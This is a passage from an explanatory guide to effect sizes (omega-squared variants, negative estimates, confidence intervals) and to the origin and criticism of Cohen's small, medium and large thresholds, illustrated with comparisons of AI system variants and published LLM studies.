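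In his 2013 guide, Lakens himself recommended versions of eta-squared for practical reasons, calling the difference from omega-squared typically small. Two years later, after running simulations, he compared using eta-squared to boarding a flight from New York to Amsterdam and landing in Berlin. Kroes and Finley think the comparison may be a little exaggerated, but they agree with his conclusion. Comparisons of AI variants commonly use five or ten runs per variant, and omega-squared takes one line of code to compute, so there is little reason to accept the bias of eta-squared.

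### Total and partial omega-squared

Many experiments vary more than one thing. Suppose the developer runs A, B and C with both a small and a large token budget (the amount of text an agent may produce), with five runs of each combination. The variants' means are still 60, 62 and 65, averaged over the two budgets. The larger budget adds 8 points to every variant's mean, and the standard deviation within each combination is still 4.

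SS(variants) is still 126.7 and F is still 3.96, but the budget adds 480 to the total sum of squares, which rises to 990.7. The ordinary, or *total*, omega-squared for the choice of variant is now 94.7 / 1,006.7, or 0.094. The variants differ as much as before, but they account for a smaller share of the variation because the total has grown.

*Partial omega-squared* leaves out the variation due to the other factors:

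partial ω² = df × (F − 1) / [df × (F − 1) + N]

Here df is the factor's degrees of freedom, and N is the total number of runs. For the variants, the formula gives 0.165, the same as in the one-way experiment. In a one-way design, total and partial omega-squared are always identical.

Total omega-squared is suitable for comparing factors within an experiment, because the denominator is the same for every factor. In this experiment, the total omega-squared is 0.461 for the budget, almost five times the 0.094 for the variants. Partial omega-squared values have different denominators, so they are not shares of the same total. They are suitable for power calculations and usually for comparing experiments with different designs.

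Whether a partial value is a fair summary depends on where the other factor came from. The developer created the variation in token budgets, and an experiment with one fixed budget would not contain it, so removing it makes sense. If the second factor were instead the language of the tasks, and the agent's users wrote in both English and Spanish, the differences between languages would be part of the normal variation in its performance. Removing them would make the variants' share too large to compare with results from a study that did not separate the languages. *Effect Sizes for ANOVAs*, a guide to the statistical package effectsize, recommends a third version for such cases, the *generalized* form, which removes only the variation that the experimenter introduced.

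### Repeated items and randomly chosen variants

The formulas so far assume independent observations. When all the variants answer the same items and the item is the unit of analysis, the design has *repeated measures*, which extends the paired comparison to any number of variants. The variation then has three parts: differences between variants, differences in difficulty between items, and a remainder. The F-test compares the first part with the remainder alone, so an omega-squared calculated from F leaves out the differences between items and can be much larger than one that includes them.

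The film ratings from Lakens's guide show by how much. If two separate groups of ten people each rate one film, omega-squared is 0.21. If the same ten people produce the same ratings of both films, the calculation from F gives 0.68. Kroes and Finley recommend a formula that keeps the differences between people (or items) in the total. In terms of variants and items, it is

ω² = [SS(variants) − (k − 1) × MS(remainder)] / [SS(total) + MS(items)]

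For the film ratings, it gives 0.23, close to the result for separate groups. It requires the full ANOVA table, because the variation between items can't be calculated from F alone.

Some textbook authors reject this solution. They hold that omega-squared can't be calculated for repeated measures because the remainder mixes random error with real differences in how each person responds to the treatments. Kroes and Finley reply that keeping the variation between people in the total avoids the problem. In tests of AI systems, repeated answers to each item can separate the two components. Psychologists can seldom do this because people remember their earlier answers.

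The formulas also assume that the variants are *fixed*, meaning that the developer chose A, B and C and wants to know about those three. A factor is *random* when its levels are a sample from a larger set. An example would be three prompts drawn from hundreds of possible wordings, in a study of how much wording matters in general. The variance of interest is then that of all the wordings, which three sampled ones tend to understate. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation:

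ICC = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

With n = 10 runs for each prompt and the same F of 3.96, the random-effects estimate is 0.228, compared with 0.165 for fixed effects. Both use the same scores, but the random-effects estimate applies to the whole set of wordings from which the prompts were drawn. Designs that mix fixed and random factors have different expected mean squares, so they need different formulas.

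### Negative estimates

Omega-squared can be negative, even though the share of variance it estimates cannot. This happens whenever F is below 1, meaning the variants' means are closer together than we would expect from chance alone. If the three means had been 62, 62.5 and 63, F would be 0.16 and omega-squared would be −0.060. With three identical variants and 10 runs each, about 62 percent of experiments would give a negative value.

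Okada's 2016 simulations show how common this is when true differences exist. All of them had four groups:

| True share of variance | Negative with 5 per group | Negative with 10 per group | Negative with 20 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 55% | 54% | 49% |
| 0.059 | 43% | 31% | 15% |
| 0.138 | 26% | 10% | 1% |

Researchers often report a negative estimate as zero, which is the advice in some textbooks. Zero is the most sensible interpretation for a single experiment, but replacing negative estimates with zero makes the average across many experiments too high. Omega-squared is nearly unbiased because its underestimates balance its overestimates, and the replacement shrinks some of the underestimates. With a true share of 0.010 and five observations per group, the average after replacement was 0.057, almost six times the true share. With 20 per group, it was still 1.9 times the true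 share.

Okada, Lakens, and Kroes and Finley all advise reporting a negative estimate as it is, and Kroes and Finley add that authors should state in words that it indicates no effect. In a small sample, a negative estimate is probably due to chance, and more runs would be worthwhile. In a large sample, it suggests that the true share is close to zero.

### Why a significant result can have an interval that touches zero

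Omega-squared needs a confidence interval as much as d does. Statistical software finds one through the noncentral F distribution, which describes the values of F to expect when the population means really differ. A parameter called λ measures how far apart they are. The software searches for the smallest and largest λ that are compatible with the observed F, and then converts each one to a share of variance:

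ω² = λ / (λ + N)

In the invented example, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.43. It includes zero even though the ANOVA is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.03).

The F-test is significant even though the 95% interval touches zero, because the test puts its whole 5 percent in the upper tail, while the interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end. The test uses only the upper tail because differences between means in any direction make F larger, so only a large F is evidence against the null hypothesis. The interval's lower limit is above zero only if the p-value, the probability of an F at least this large when the true share is zero, is below 0.025. Here p is 0.031. The two results differ in this way whenever p is between 0.025 and 0.05.

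Lakens therefore recommends a 90% interval, which excludes zero exactly when p is below 0.05. For the example, it runs from 0.01 to 0.39. The effectsize package instead gives a one-sided 95% interval, which here would be reported as "0.01 to 1.00". Its lower limit matches that of the 90% interval, but its upper limit is always 1, whatever the data, and is not an estimate.

All these intervals assume normally distributed scores. Abeykoonge (2026), in *Investigating Confidence Intervals for Effect Sizes in One-Way ANOVA*, tested three kinds of interval on simulated data from three groups of 5 to 100 observations. With small samples and skewed scores, all three contained the true share less often than they should have, including the two that used bootstrapping, which resamples the observed data instead of relying on a theoretical distribution. Kroes and Finley found no agreed method for calculating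 intervals in designs with repeated measures.

### What a share of variance leaves out

You can't tell from an omega-squared of 0.165 which variant is best or which variants differ. The value would stay the same if A and C swapped scores. In the example, B lies between A and C, but the value would also be the same if A and B both averaged 60 and C averaged 64.4. A developer might consider B as a compromise in the example, but B would offer nothing over A if their averages were equal. To answer these questions, a developer needs the means and comparisons between pairs of variants.

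The share also doesn't show how large the differences are in percentage points. Means of 60.0, 60.2 and 60.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4 also give 0.165, although the best variant beats the worst by half a point instead of five.

Shares of variance can also make a difference seem smaller than it is, because they are calculated from squared distances. For A and C alone, omega-squared is 0.25, so differences between runs of the same variant account for the other three quarters of the variance. Yet d for this pair is 1.25, and a run of C beats a run of A 81 percent of the time.

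### Ranking the settings of a pathology model

Omega-squared is most useful when an experiment varies many settings at once and the researcher wants to know which ones deserve further study. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*. They studied how to show digitised microscope slides of human tissue to GPT-5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. A slide can contain billions of pixels, far more than GPT-5 accepts, so researchers usually give the model a random selection of small patches.

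The experiment tested 72 configurations, formed by combining four settings: patch size (four levels), magnification (three), number of patches (three), and how the model received the patches (two). In *majority vote* mode, a separate copy of the model evaluates each patch and the most common answer is used. In *all-in-one* mode, a single copy receives all the patches together. Earlier studies typically used majority voting on small patches at high magnification, and concluded that general-purpose models were much worse than specialised ones.

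Weihrauch and colleagues first tried all 72 configurations on 20 slides from each of five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they ran an ANOVA on the 72 accuracies and calculated omega-squared for every setting and every pair of settings, replacing negative values with zero. The mode appeared to account for a substantial share of the variance, especially in the organ and cancer classification tasks. The number of patches accounted for very little.

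They warn against using these values for more than a ranking. ANOVA assumes independent observations, but all 72 configurations saw the same slides, and the majority votes with 10 and 20 patches reused answers from the votes with 30, so they did not test for significance. With only 20 slides per benchmark and many effects to examine, some patterns were likely to be noise. They carried forward only the finding that was large and consistent across benchmarks, the advantage of the all-in-one mode.

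In the follow-up, Weihrauch and colleagues used all 934 questions in the five benchmarks. They first changed only the mode, keeping the patch settings of earlier studies, and all-in-one was better on every benchmark. They then tested the 36 combinations of the other three settings in all-in-one mode. For each benchmark, the table shows the gain from changing the mode, the accuracy with the earlier protocol, and the accuracy with the best configuration for that benchmark.

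| Benchmark and task | Gain from all-in-one alone (points) | Earlier protocol | Best configuration | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA, type of cancer | 8.7 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 28.8 |
| GTEx, organ | 5.6 | 38.1% | 71.6% | 33.5 |
| PANDA, grade of cancer | 5.7 | 21.5% | 31.0% | 9.5 |
| SlideBench, questions about slides | 2.1 | 49.0% | 61.9% | 12.9 |
| ExpertVQA, questions by pathologists | 12.5 | 39.1% | 63.3% | 24.2 |

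The main result of the small experiment's ranking held up, since the mode mattered everywhere, but the ranking was not a reliable way to predict where it would matter most. Based on the shares, the mode should have mattered most on the classification tasks, and Weihrauch and colleagues expected only modest differences in question answering, but the largest gain came on ExpertVQA. Twenty slides are too few to determine where the effect is largest. A share of variance also depends on everything else that varies, so the mode can have a small share on a benchmark where it adds many points if patch size and magnification affect the score even more.

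A second ANOVA, on the 36 all-in-one configurations, found that patch size and magnification were the most important of the remaining settings. Single settings and pairs of settings left 12 percent of the variance unexplained on GTEx, 20 percent on TCGA, 40 percent on SlideBench and 80 percent on PANDA. Weihrauch and colleagues attribute the high figure for PANDA to the difficulty of grading cancer, which the model does badly in any configuration. But difficulty alone cannot explain it, because a task that is equally hard for every configuration lowers all the accuracies without spreading them apart. The settings probably made little difference on PANDA, so most of the small variance there came from random variation and three-way combinations of settings.

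The total gains are somewhat overstated, because the same questions were used to choose the best configuration and to measure it. As a check, Weihrauch and colleagues fixed one compromise configuration and tested it on 185 slides that had not been used to choose it. With both in the all-in-one mode, it was more accurate than small patches at high magnification by 3.8 points for GPT-5, 7.2 for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 23.4 for Gemini 3 Flash.

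## Where the thresholds for small, medium and large come from

By convention, the difference between variants A and C is large. Its d of 1.25 is above the threshold of 0.8, and the omega-squared of 0.165 for all three variants is above 0.14. Both thresholds come from values that Jacob Cohen chose for planning experiments, before there are results to label.

### Naming an effect before collecting data

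Power depends on the sample size, the significance level and the true effect size. Any three of these four quantities determine the fourth, so a researcher must specify an effect size to calculate how many observations to collect.

The significance tests that psychologists learned in the 1940s and 1950s did not require them to specify an effect size. The tests followed Ronald Fisher, who tested the null hypothesis of no difference against any difference at all, but nobody can calculate power without specifying the size of the difference. From 1928, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had proposed testing the null hypothesis against an exact alternative, such as a difference of 5 points, but psychology textbooks barely mentioned the idea.

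In *Things I Have Learned (So Far)* (1990), Cohen recalls being taught as a graduate student that the proper sample size was 30 per group. Years later he worked out that 30 per group gives only a 47 percent chance of detecting a medium effect. A fellow student had used 20 per group, which gives a 33 percent chance, and took his nonsignificant results to refute an important branch of psychoanalytic theory.

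Cohen (1988), in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, offers conventional values for small, medium and large effects, to be used "only when no better basis" for an estimate is available. He imagines an anthropologist who compares the heights of two social classes. She knows that the standard deviation of height is about 2.5 inches and wants to detect a difference of 2 inches, so d is 0.8. A psychologist with a newly written test of learning ability knows neither the standard deviation nor what difference to look for, and could use the conventional values instead.

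### The 1962 review of published experiments

Cohen first used three standard effect sizes to check how much power published studies had. Replication Index's *Reader's Digest* summarizes his 1962 article. He took 70 articles from one volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*, with 2,088 tests of their main hypotheses. For each test he calculated the chance of a significant result if the true effect were small, medium or large, ignoring the effects the studies had observed. He then averaged the results within each article. Mean power was 18 percent for small effects, 48 percent for medium and 83 percent for large.

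For a difference between two means, the small, medium and large values were then 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. The medium value is the same today, but the small and large values are now 0.2 and 0.8, and power is lower for smaller effects. The average sample in the review was 68 people. With two groups of 34, the change lowers power from 17 to 13 percent for a small effect and from 98 to 90 percent for a large one.

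Cohen ended the 1962 article by recommending that researchers routinely calculate power and use the same three effect sizes as conventions. The values he had needed for a survey became defaults for planning new studies.

### A difference visible to the naked eye

Thirty years later, Cohen explained in *A Power Primer* (1992) how he had chosen the values. He meant a medium effect to be one that a careful observer would probably notice with the naked eye. A small effect was noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect was as far above medium as small was below it. With medium at 0.5 and a step of 0.3, small is 0.2 and large is 0.8. He chose the definitions subjectively, adjusted them slightly in the early years, and kept them fixed from the 1977 edition of his handbook on.

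In the 1988 edition, Cohen writes that the values had no better basis than his own intuition. He illustrates them with familiar differences. The small example is the height difference between girls of 15 and 16, about half an inch, and a medium one is the difference between girls of 14 and 18, about an inch, both with a standard deviation of about 2 inches. He also gives the gap in average IQ between clerical and semi-skilled workers as a medium difference, and suggests the gap between people with a PhD and typical first-year college students as a large one.

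The table adds the sample sizes from the 1992 article, for 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

| Size | d in 1962 | d since 1977 | Example: heights of girls aged | Sample size per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.25 | 0.2 | 15 and 16 | 393 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.5 | 14 and 18 | 64 |
| Large | 1.00 | 0.8 | 13 and 18 | 26 |

The approximation from earlier, n = 15.7 / d², gives almost the same numbers (393, 63 and 25). The early adjustments mattered for anyone planning a study, because lowering the small effect from 0.25 to 0.2 raised the required sample by more than half, from about 250 people per group to 393.

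The target of 80 percent is another of Cohen's conventions. It means accepting a 20 percent risk of missing a real effect, four times the 5 percent risk of a false alarm. He thought a much higher target would require more participants than most researchers could afford.

Cohen also mentions some evidence for the medium value. Surveys had found that it was close to the average observed effect in various fields, but published effects tend to be too large, so the average true effect is probably smaller.

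### Deriving 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14

The thresholds for shares of variance follow from the values of d. Suppose that two variants have equal numbers of runs and their true means are d standard deviations apart. Each mean then lies d/2 from the overall mean, so the standard deviation of the two means is also d/2. Cohen's f is this standard deviation divided by the one within groups, and since d is already in within-group units,

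f = d / 2

In the same units, the variance within groups is 1 and the variance between them is f². The total is 1 + f², so the share that lies between groups is

share of variance = f² / (1 + f²)

| Size | d | f | f² | Share of variance | Usual rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0588 | 0.06 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.1379 | 0.14 |

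The rounded values appear in teaching materials such as East Carolina University's *Cohen's Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects*, which lists 1, 6 and 14 percent for ANOVA. The same sheet gives 16 percent for a d of 0.8, although this is the same effect as an f of 0.40, which corresponds to 14 percent. The 16 percent is probably f² before dividing by 1 + f².

The match between d and the share of variance holds only for groups of equal size. If one variant contributed 10 percent of the runs, a d of 0.5 would correspond to a share of about 0.02 instead of 0.06, because a small group adds little to the total variance even when its mean is far from the rest.

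For three or more groups, Cohen kept the same values of f, which means that a "medium" effect can cover a wider gap between the best and worst variants when there are more of them. In the invented example, the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, so a medium f of 0.25 means that the variants' true means have a standard deviation of 1 point. The gap between the highest and lowest mean is then:

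| Variants | Arrangement of the means | Gap between best and worst (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | | 2.0 |
| 3 | Evenly spaced | 2.4 |
| 7 | Evenly spaced | 3.0 |
| 7 | Five in the middle, one at each end | 3.7 |

Cohen's example has seven occupations, from house painters to linemen, whose average IQs are evenly spaced from 98 to 107. With a standard deviation of 12 within each occupation, this spread is a medium effect.

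### Population shares and sample estimates

The derivation uses true means and variances, so 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14 are shares of variance in a population. Cohen calls this population share eta-squared and notes that researchers can estimate it with sample eta-squared, epsilon-squared or omega-squared. Later users apply the thresholds to all three estimates, but omega-squared matches the thresholds better than sample eta-squared does, because sample eta-squared is biased upward.

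In *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025), language models answered questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, while playing people from three socioeconomic groups. For these questions, the paper applies thresholds of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14 to the sample eta-squared, citing Cohen's 1988 book. For other questions, it uses an epsilon-squared calculated from ranks, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and cites the same book. Those are Cohen's values for correlation coefficients, which are not shares of variance. A share of 0.14 would therefore count as large for the SAT questions and small for the others.

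### From typical values to lower bounds

Cohen's values were typical examples of each size. In the 1988 book, a researcher who expects a small effect might plan for a d of 0.2 or 0.3, and one who expects a large effect might plan for 0.8 or 1.0. Cohen did not say where small ends and medium begins, and a researcher doesn't need that boundary to choose a sample size.

Many later users treat the same numbers as the lower bounds of categories, so a d from 0.2 up to 0.5 is small, from 0.5 up to 0.8 is medium, and 0.8 or more is large. The two readings can give different labels. The difference between C and B has a d of 0.75, which is close to Cohen's typical large effect but falls in the medium category.

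Fixed boundaries also give tiny differences too much weight. For B against A, d is 0.50 and Hedges' g is 0.48, so the effect in the same 20 runs is medium before the small-sample correction and small after it. The change hardly matters for planning, since it raises the required number of runs per variant from about 63 to 68.

Cohen designed the labels for power analysis, but they spread much further than power analysis did. By 1988, he could report that researchers had widely adopted his conventions, including in surveys of effect sizes and in meta-analyses, where the results already exist. *A Power Primer* cites a review by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer of 54 psychology articles from 1984. Two of the articles mentioned power, and none estimated it. Average power had not improved since Cohen's own review.

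### The labels in AI research

Some AI researchers still use Cohen's values to choose sample sizes. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) includes an experiment with two kinds of prompt and three language models. The researchers assumed a medium effect, with an f of 0.25, so they needed 128 agents to test the effect of the prompt with 80 percent power. This matches Cohen's figure of 64 per group. They used at least 49 agents for each of the six combinations of prompt and model, or at least 147 per prompt.

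Papers that use the values to categorize finished results are easy to find. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compares the length of language models' answers under different combinations of prompt and response language. It cites Cohen for a scale on which a d of at least 0.2 is small, at least 0.5 medium and at least 0.8 large.

The thresholds are also sometimes treated as common knowledge and given without a citation. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), which presents software for evaluating language models on very large datasets, describes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as conventionally small, medium and large, but does not list Cohen in its references.

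Other papers change the scale. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a statistical appendix describes the conventional thresholds as small below 0.2, medium around 0.5, large above 0.8 and very large above 1.5. Cohen's typical small effect has become the upper limit of the category, and a d of 0.3 has no clear label. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) keeps Cohen's three numbers as boundaries but adds another at 1.2 and renames the categories. The resulting labels for two of the invented comparisons are:

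| Scale | C − B (d = 0.75) | C − A (d = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's values as lower bounds | Medium | Large |
| *Question Difficulty Estimation* | Moderate | Very strong |

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way to measure whether a model imitates an author's style closely enough to infringe copyright, applies the d thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to a different statistic, Cliff's delta. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random score from one group is higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.8 corresponds to a Cliff's delta of 0.43, which counts as small under these thresholds. An effect would need a d of about 1.8 to count as large. At that d, a random score from the higher-scoring group beats one from the other group 90 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent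 at a d of 0.8.

The exact thresholds can make no difference when an effect is well above all of them. *Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) describes an AI tutor whose prompt tells it to treat the learner as an autonomous person. The abstract calls the resulting improvements large, with d between 1.34 and 1.92 across three language models, well above the threshold of 0.8. If scores are normally distributed, the new prompt would score higher in 83 to 91 percent of random comparisons. However, language models played both the tutor and the learner and judged the quality of their conversations. The effect is large compared with the variation in the judge's scores, but the experiment did not measure whether any human student learned more.

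## Objections to the thresholds, and the replies

Most critics of Cohen's thresholds object to their use as labels for finished results. Some of the objections also apply to planning a study, the purpose Cohen designed the thresholds for.

### The values are arbitrary

Calling an effect large is informative only if some criterion determines which effects are large. Critics point out that no scientific criterion produced Cohen's thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and conclude that researchers should not use them. Gignac and Szodorai (2016), in *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers*, trace the values to a qualitative impression rather than an analysis of data. Even Lenth (2001), who opposes their use in *Some Practical Guidelines for Effective Sample Size Determination*, attributes them to an extensive survey of results in the social sciences, although Cohen had relied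 on his own intuition.

Cohen himself called the thresholds "necessarily somewhat arbitrary" in 1962, as quoted in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019). He offered them only for cases where a researcher has nothing better. He later told friends that he regretted suggesting them at all, according to *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019).

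An arbitrary convention can still be useful, as the 0.05 significance level is. A standard medium effect lets a reviewer check the power of many studies in the same way. In the review by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer that Cohen discusses, 7 of the 54 psychology articles treated a nonsignificant result as confirmation that there was no effect, but the median power of those tests to detect a medium effect was only 25 percent. This criticism depends little on the exact definition of medium. For a t-test with that power, raising the medium value from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the power only to about 34 percent.

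The arbitrariness matters more when an author presents the label as a finding. If the author calls C's lead over A large only because 1.25 is more than 0.8, the reader learns less from the word than from the number.

### The values are inconsistent

A researcher can compare two variants with a t-test, a correlation between the score and a 0/1 code for the variant, or a regression with the variant as the only predictor. These are forms of the same analysis and give the same p-value, so the effect should count as the same size in each. Cohen's thresholds, however, label it differently depending on the form. Critics conclude that the labels partly reflect the researcher's choice of test.

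The table gives Cohen's values for four kinds of analysis. The last column converts each large effect to the equivalent d for two groups of equal size.

| Analysis | Measure | Small, medium, large | Shares of variance | Large effect as d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two means | d | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 1%, 6%, 14% | 0.80 |
| ANOVA | f | 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 | 1%, 6%, 14% | 0.80 |
| Correlation | r | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1%, 9%, 25% | 1.15 |
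| Multiple regression | f² | 0.02, 0.15, 0.35 | 2%, 13%, 26% | 1.18 |

For groups of equal size, the conversion from d to a correlation is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

A d of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37. If the thresholds are lower bounds, any d from 0.8 to 1.15 is large as a difference between means but medium as a correlation. C's lead over B has a d of 0.75, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.35 and 12 percent of the variance. This lead is medium by the thresholds for mean differences and correlations, but small by those for regression.

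The inconsistency also affects sample sizes. For 80 percent power to detect a medium effect, Cohen gives a total of 128 people for a t-test (64 per group), but only 85 for a correlation and 67 for a regression with two predictors. A regression with one predictor would need about 55. A researcher who planned a two-group experiment as a regression would therefore collect fewer than half as many observations as one who planned it as a t-test, and would have only about 45 percent power if d were really 0.5. The same problem arises with pass-or-fail outcomes, where a medium effect requires 126 people for a comparison of two proportions but 87 for a chi-square test on the same table.

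Part of the mismatch between the thresholds for d and r disappears if the two groups are the upper and lower halves of a continuous trait, such as people with above-average and below-average anxiety. Splitting the trait discards information, so the correlation with the unsplit trait is about 1.25 times as high as the correlation with the split one. A d of 0.5 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, which is Cohen's medium value, and a d of 0.8 to 0.47, close to his large one. But two prompts or two models are not halves of a continuous trait, so this explanation does not apply to AI variants.

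Cohen himself described the thresholds as only approximately consistent across measures, so labels based on different statistics are not directly comparable. Researchers can still use the thresholds if they name the measure and convert all effects to the same scale before comparing them.

Shares of variance also distort comparisons between effects, as Funder and Ozer illustrate with a game. A player tosses a nickel (5 cents) and a dime (10 cents) and wins each coin that lands heads. The correlation with the total payoff is 0.447 for the nickel and 0.894 for the dime, which matches the dime's double value. Squaring the correlations gives shares of 20 and 80 percent, which make the dime look four times as important. Likewise, the threshold for omega-squared rises fourteenfold from small to large, from 0.01 to 0.14, while the corresponding d only quadruples. Squared measures are still useful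 because the shares add up to 100 percent, but Cohen's f is less misleading for judging the size of a difference because it is not squared.

### Importance depends on context

Whether an effect matters depends on the outcome, the number of people affected and the cost of producing it. The formulas for d, r and omega-squared include none of these, so no fixed threshold on these measures can separate important effects from unimportant ones.

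The standard example is the Physicians' Health Study, in which about 22,000 male American doctors took either aspirin or a placebo every other day. A 1988 news report that the University of Waterloo keeps online has the number of heart attacks, and the review *Aspirin prophylaxis in patients at low risk for cardiovascular disease* has the group sizes:

| Group | Doctors | Heart attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
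| Aspirin | 11,037 | 104 | 0.94% |
| Placebo | 11,034 | 189 | 1.71% |

In the Physicians' Health Study, the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was 0.034, which accounts for about 0.1 percent of the variance. That correlation is a third of Cohen's threshold for a small correlation, but the organisers ended the aspirin part of the trial early, in January 1988. Veeva's trial record, *compliance in the physicians health study*, gives a "statistically extreme benefit" as one reason. In the final results, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Physicians' Health Study (Aspirin component)* (2010), aspirin reduced the risk of a heart attack by 44 percent (95% confidence interval 30 to 55 percent).

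The correlation is tiny mainly because heart attacks were rare. If aspirin had prevented every heart attack in the group that took it, and the placebo group had still had 189, the correlation would have been only 0.093. Even a perfect drug would have fallen below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) explain this with a comparison from the psychologist Christopher Ferguson. Wearing a bulletproof vest has a large effect on the survival of people who get shot, but a very small one in a sample that includes millions of people who are never shot.

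Primbs and colleagues warn against citing aspirin as proof that small effects in general are important. Psychologists testing a treatment for depression normally recruit depressed people, so a small correlation in their data is more likely to mean that the treatment does little. Some small correlations also have nothing to do with the theory being tested. In large psychological datasets, nearly everything correlates slightly with everything else, and in some areas these background correlations may be as high as 0.10. Primbs and colleagues therefore want anyone who calls a small effect important to provide evidence, or at least an argument that others could test.

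The aspirin trial supports their caution. It did not show that aspirin saved lives overall, although *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* (Panzarella et al., 2021) says that researchers rightly considered the effect large, mainly because it saved many lives. *Aspirin Prophylaxis for the Primary Prevention of Myocardial Infarction* (U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, 1996) reports 81 cardiovascular deaths in the aspirin group and 83 in the placebo group. The aspirin group had fewer fatal heart attacks, but more sudden deaths (22 against 12) offset this, although the difference in sudden deaths could easily be due to chance. Doctors on aspirin also needed more blood transfusions. Aspirin prevented fewer than two heart attacks per thousand men per year, and the Task Force recommended neither for nor against its routine use in healthy men.

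The Task Force had to weigh heart attacks against strokes, bleeding and deaths to reach that position, and a correlation of 0.034 contains none of this information. A large effect size can mislead too. Panzarella and colleagues describe Success for All, a reading programme for schools in poor areas, which had a very large effect by Cohen's values. According to the critic they cite, it produced no meaningful improvement in students' academic performance, and a later independent study found that its students did worse than the control group.

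The objection therefore shows that the labels can't be used to judge how important a difference is. This is also true when comparing versions of an AI system, since a small difference may involve rare but serious failures, and a large one may be a gain on a benchmark that nobody's work depends on.

### A standard effect size fixes the sample size

Lenth objects to the thresholds even as a planning tool. At the usual significance level and power, planning for a medium d gives a sample of 64 per group, whatever the research question. Lenth concludes that such a calculation is "just a pretense", because choosing a small, medium or large effect amounts to choosing a large, medium or small sample.

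He gives the example of a factory that could measure parts with a machine accurate to a few microns, with a caliper, or with a school ruler. The ruler adds far more measurement error, so detecting the same physical difference would require many more parts. But planning for a medium d gives the same sample size for all three instruments, because the difference that counts as medium grows with the error.

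The same thing happens with benchmarks. The table uses three values for the standard deviation: the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, the value from the invented example, and the value from repeated runs on LiveMCPBench.

| Standard deviation between runs (points) | Difference equal to a d of 0.5 (points) | Runs per variant to detect a d of 0.5 | Runs per variant to detect 2 points |
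|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 63 | 9 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 63 | 63 |
| 5.4 | 2.7 | 63 | 114 |

For a developer who needs to detect a gain of 2 points, 63 runs would be far more than necessary on the first benchmark and too few on the third.

Lenth proposes choosing the raw difference and estimating the standard deviation separately. Researchers often can't say what difference matters, so he suggests asking what result they hope for, and then whether half of that would still be interesting. In his example, a treatment should lower blood pressure by 15 units and the standard deviation between patients is 20, so a one-sided test with 80 percent power needs 23 patients per group. The ratio, 0.75, is a good value of d because it comes from two quantities that someone has justified. Lenth also warns against using the wrong standard deviation. The maker of the blood pressure gauge might report a standard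 deviation of 2.5, but that would describe repeated readings of the same patient, and using it would make d equal to 6.

When the budget fixes the sample size, a developer can calculate the smallest true difference that the experiment would detect 80 percent of the time. With ten runs per variant and a standard deviation of 4, that difference is about 5.3 points. The developer can then decide whether the experiment is worth running, given that it would often miss smaller gains.

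Cohen's own example of a newly written test supports using the thresholds. Lenth would recommend a small pilot study, but if that is impossible, a conventional d at least makes the assumed effect size explicit. Lenth's objection does hold against planning for a medium effect out of habit when the researcher could have found out more.

### Lower values for psychology

Some critics would keep the labels "small", "medium" and "large" but change the thresholds. Funder and Ozer propose, partly in jest, lower thresholds for correlations in psychology. The conversions from these correlations to d assume two groups of equal size.

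| Label | r | Equivalent d | Funder and Ozer's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0.05 | 0.10 | Negligible for single events, but may matter in the fairly long run |
| Small | 0.10 | 0.20 | Still small for single events, but may matter more over time |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.41 | Useful even in the short run |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.63 | Potentially powerful in both the short and the long run |
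| Very large | 0.40 or more | 0.87 or more | Probably a gross overestimate |

They compare these values with published findings and familiar facts. The average correlation in large reviews of social and personality psychology is about 0.2. Gignac and Szodorai collected 708 correlations, which average 0.19, with a quarter below 0.11 and a quarter above 0.29. Taking an antihistamine correlates at about 0.11 with relief from a runny nose and sneezing, and height correlates at 0.44 with weight in American adults.

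One argument for taking small effects seriously is that they can accumulate. The psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that a baseball player's skill has a correlation of only about 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat. But a player bats about 550 times a season, and over that many attempts the difference between good and poor batters can decide where a team finishes. Similarly, if a new prompt raises an AI system's success rate by one percentage point, the system will complete about 10,000 more requests successfully in every million.

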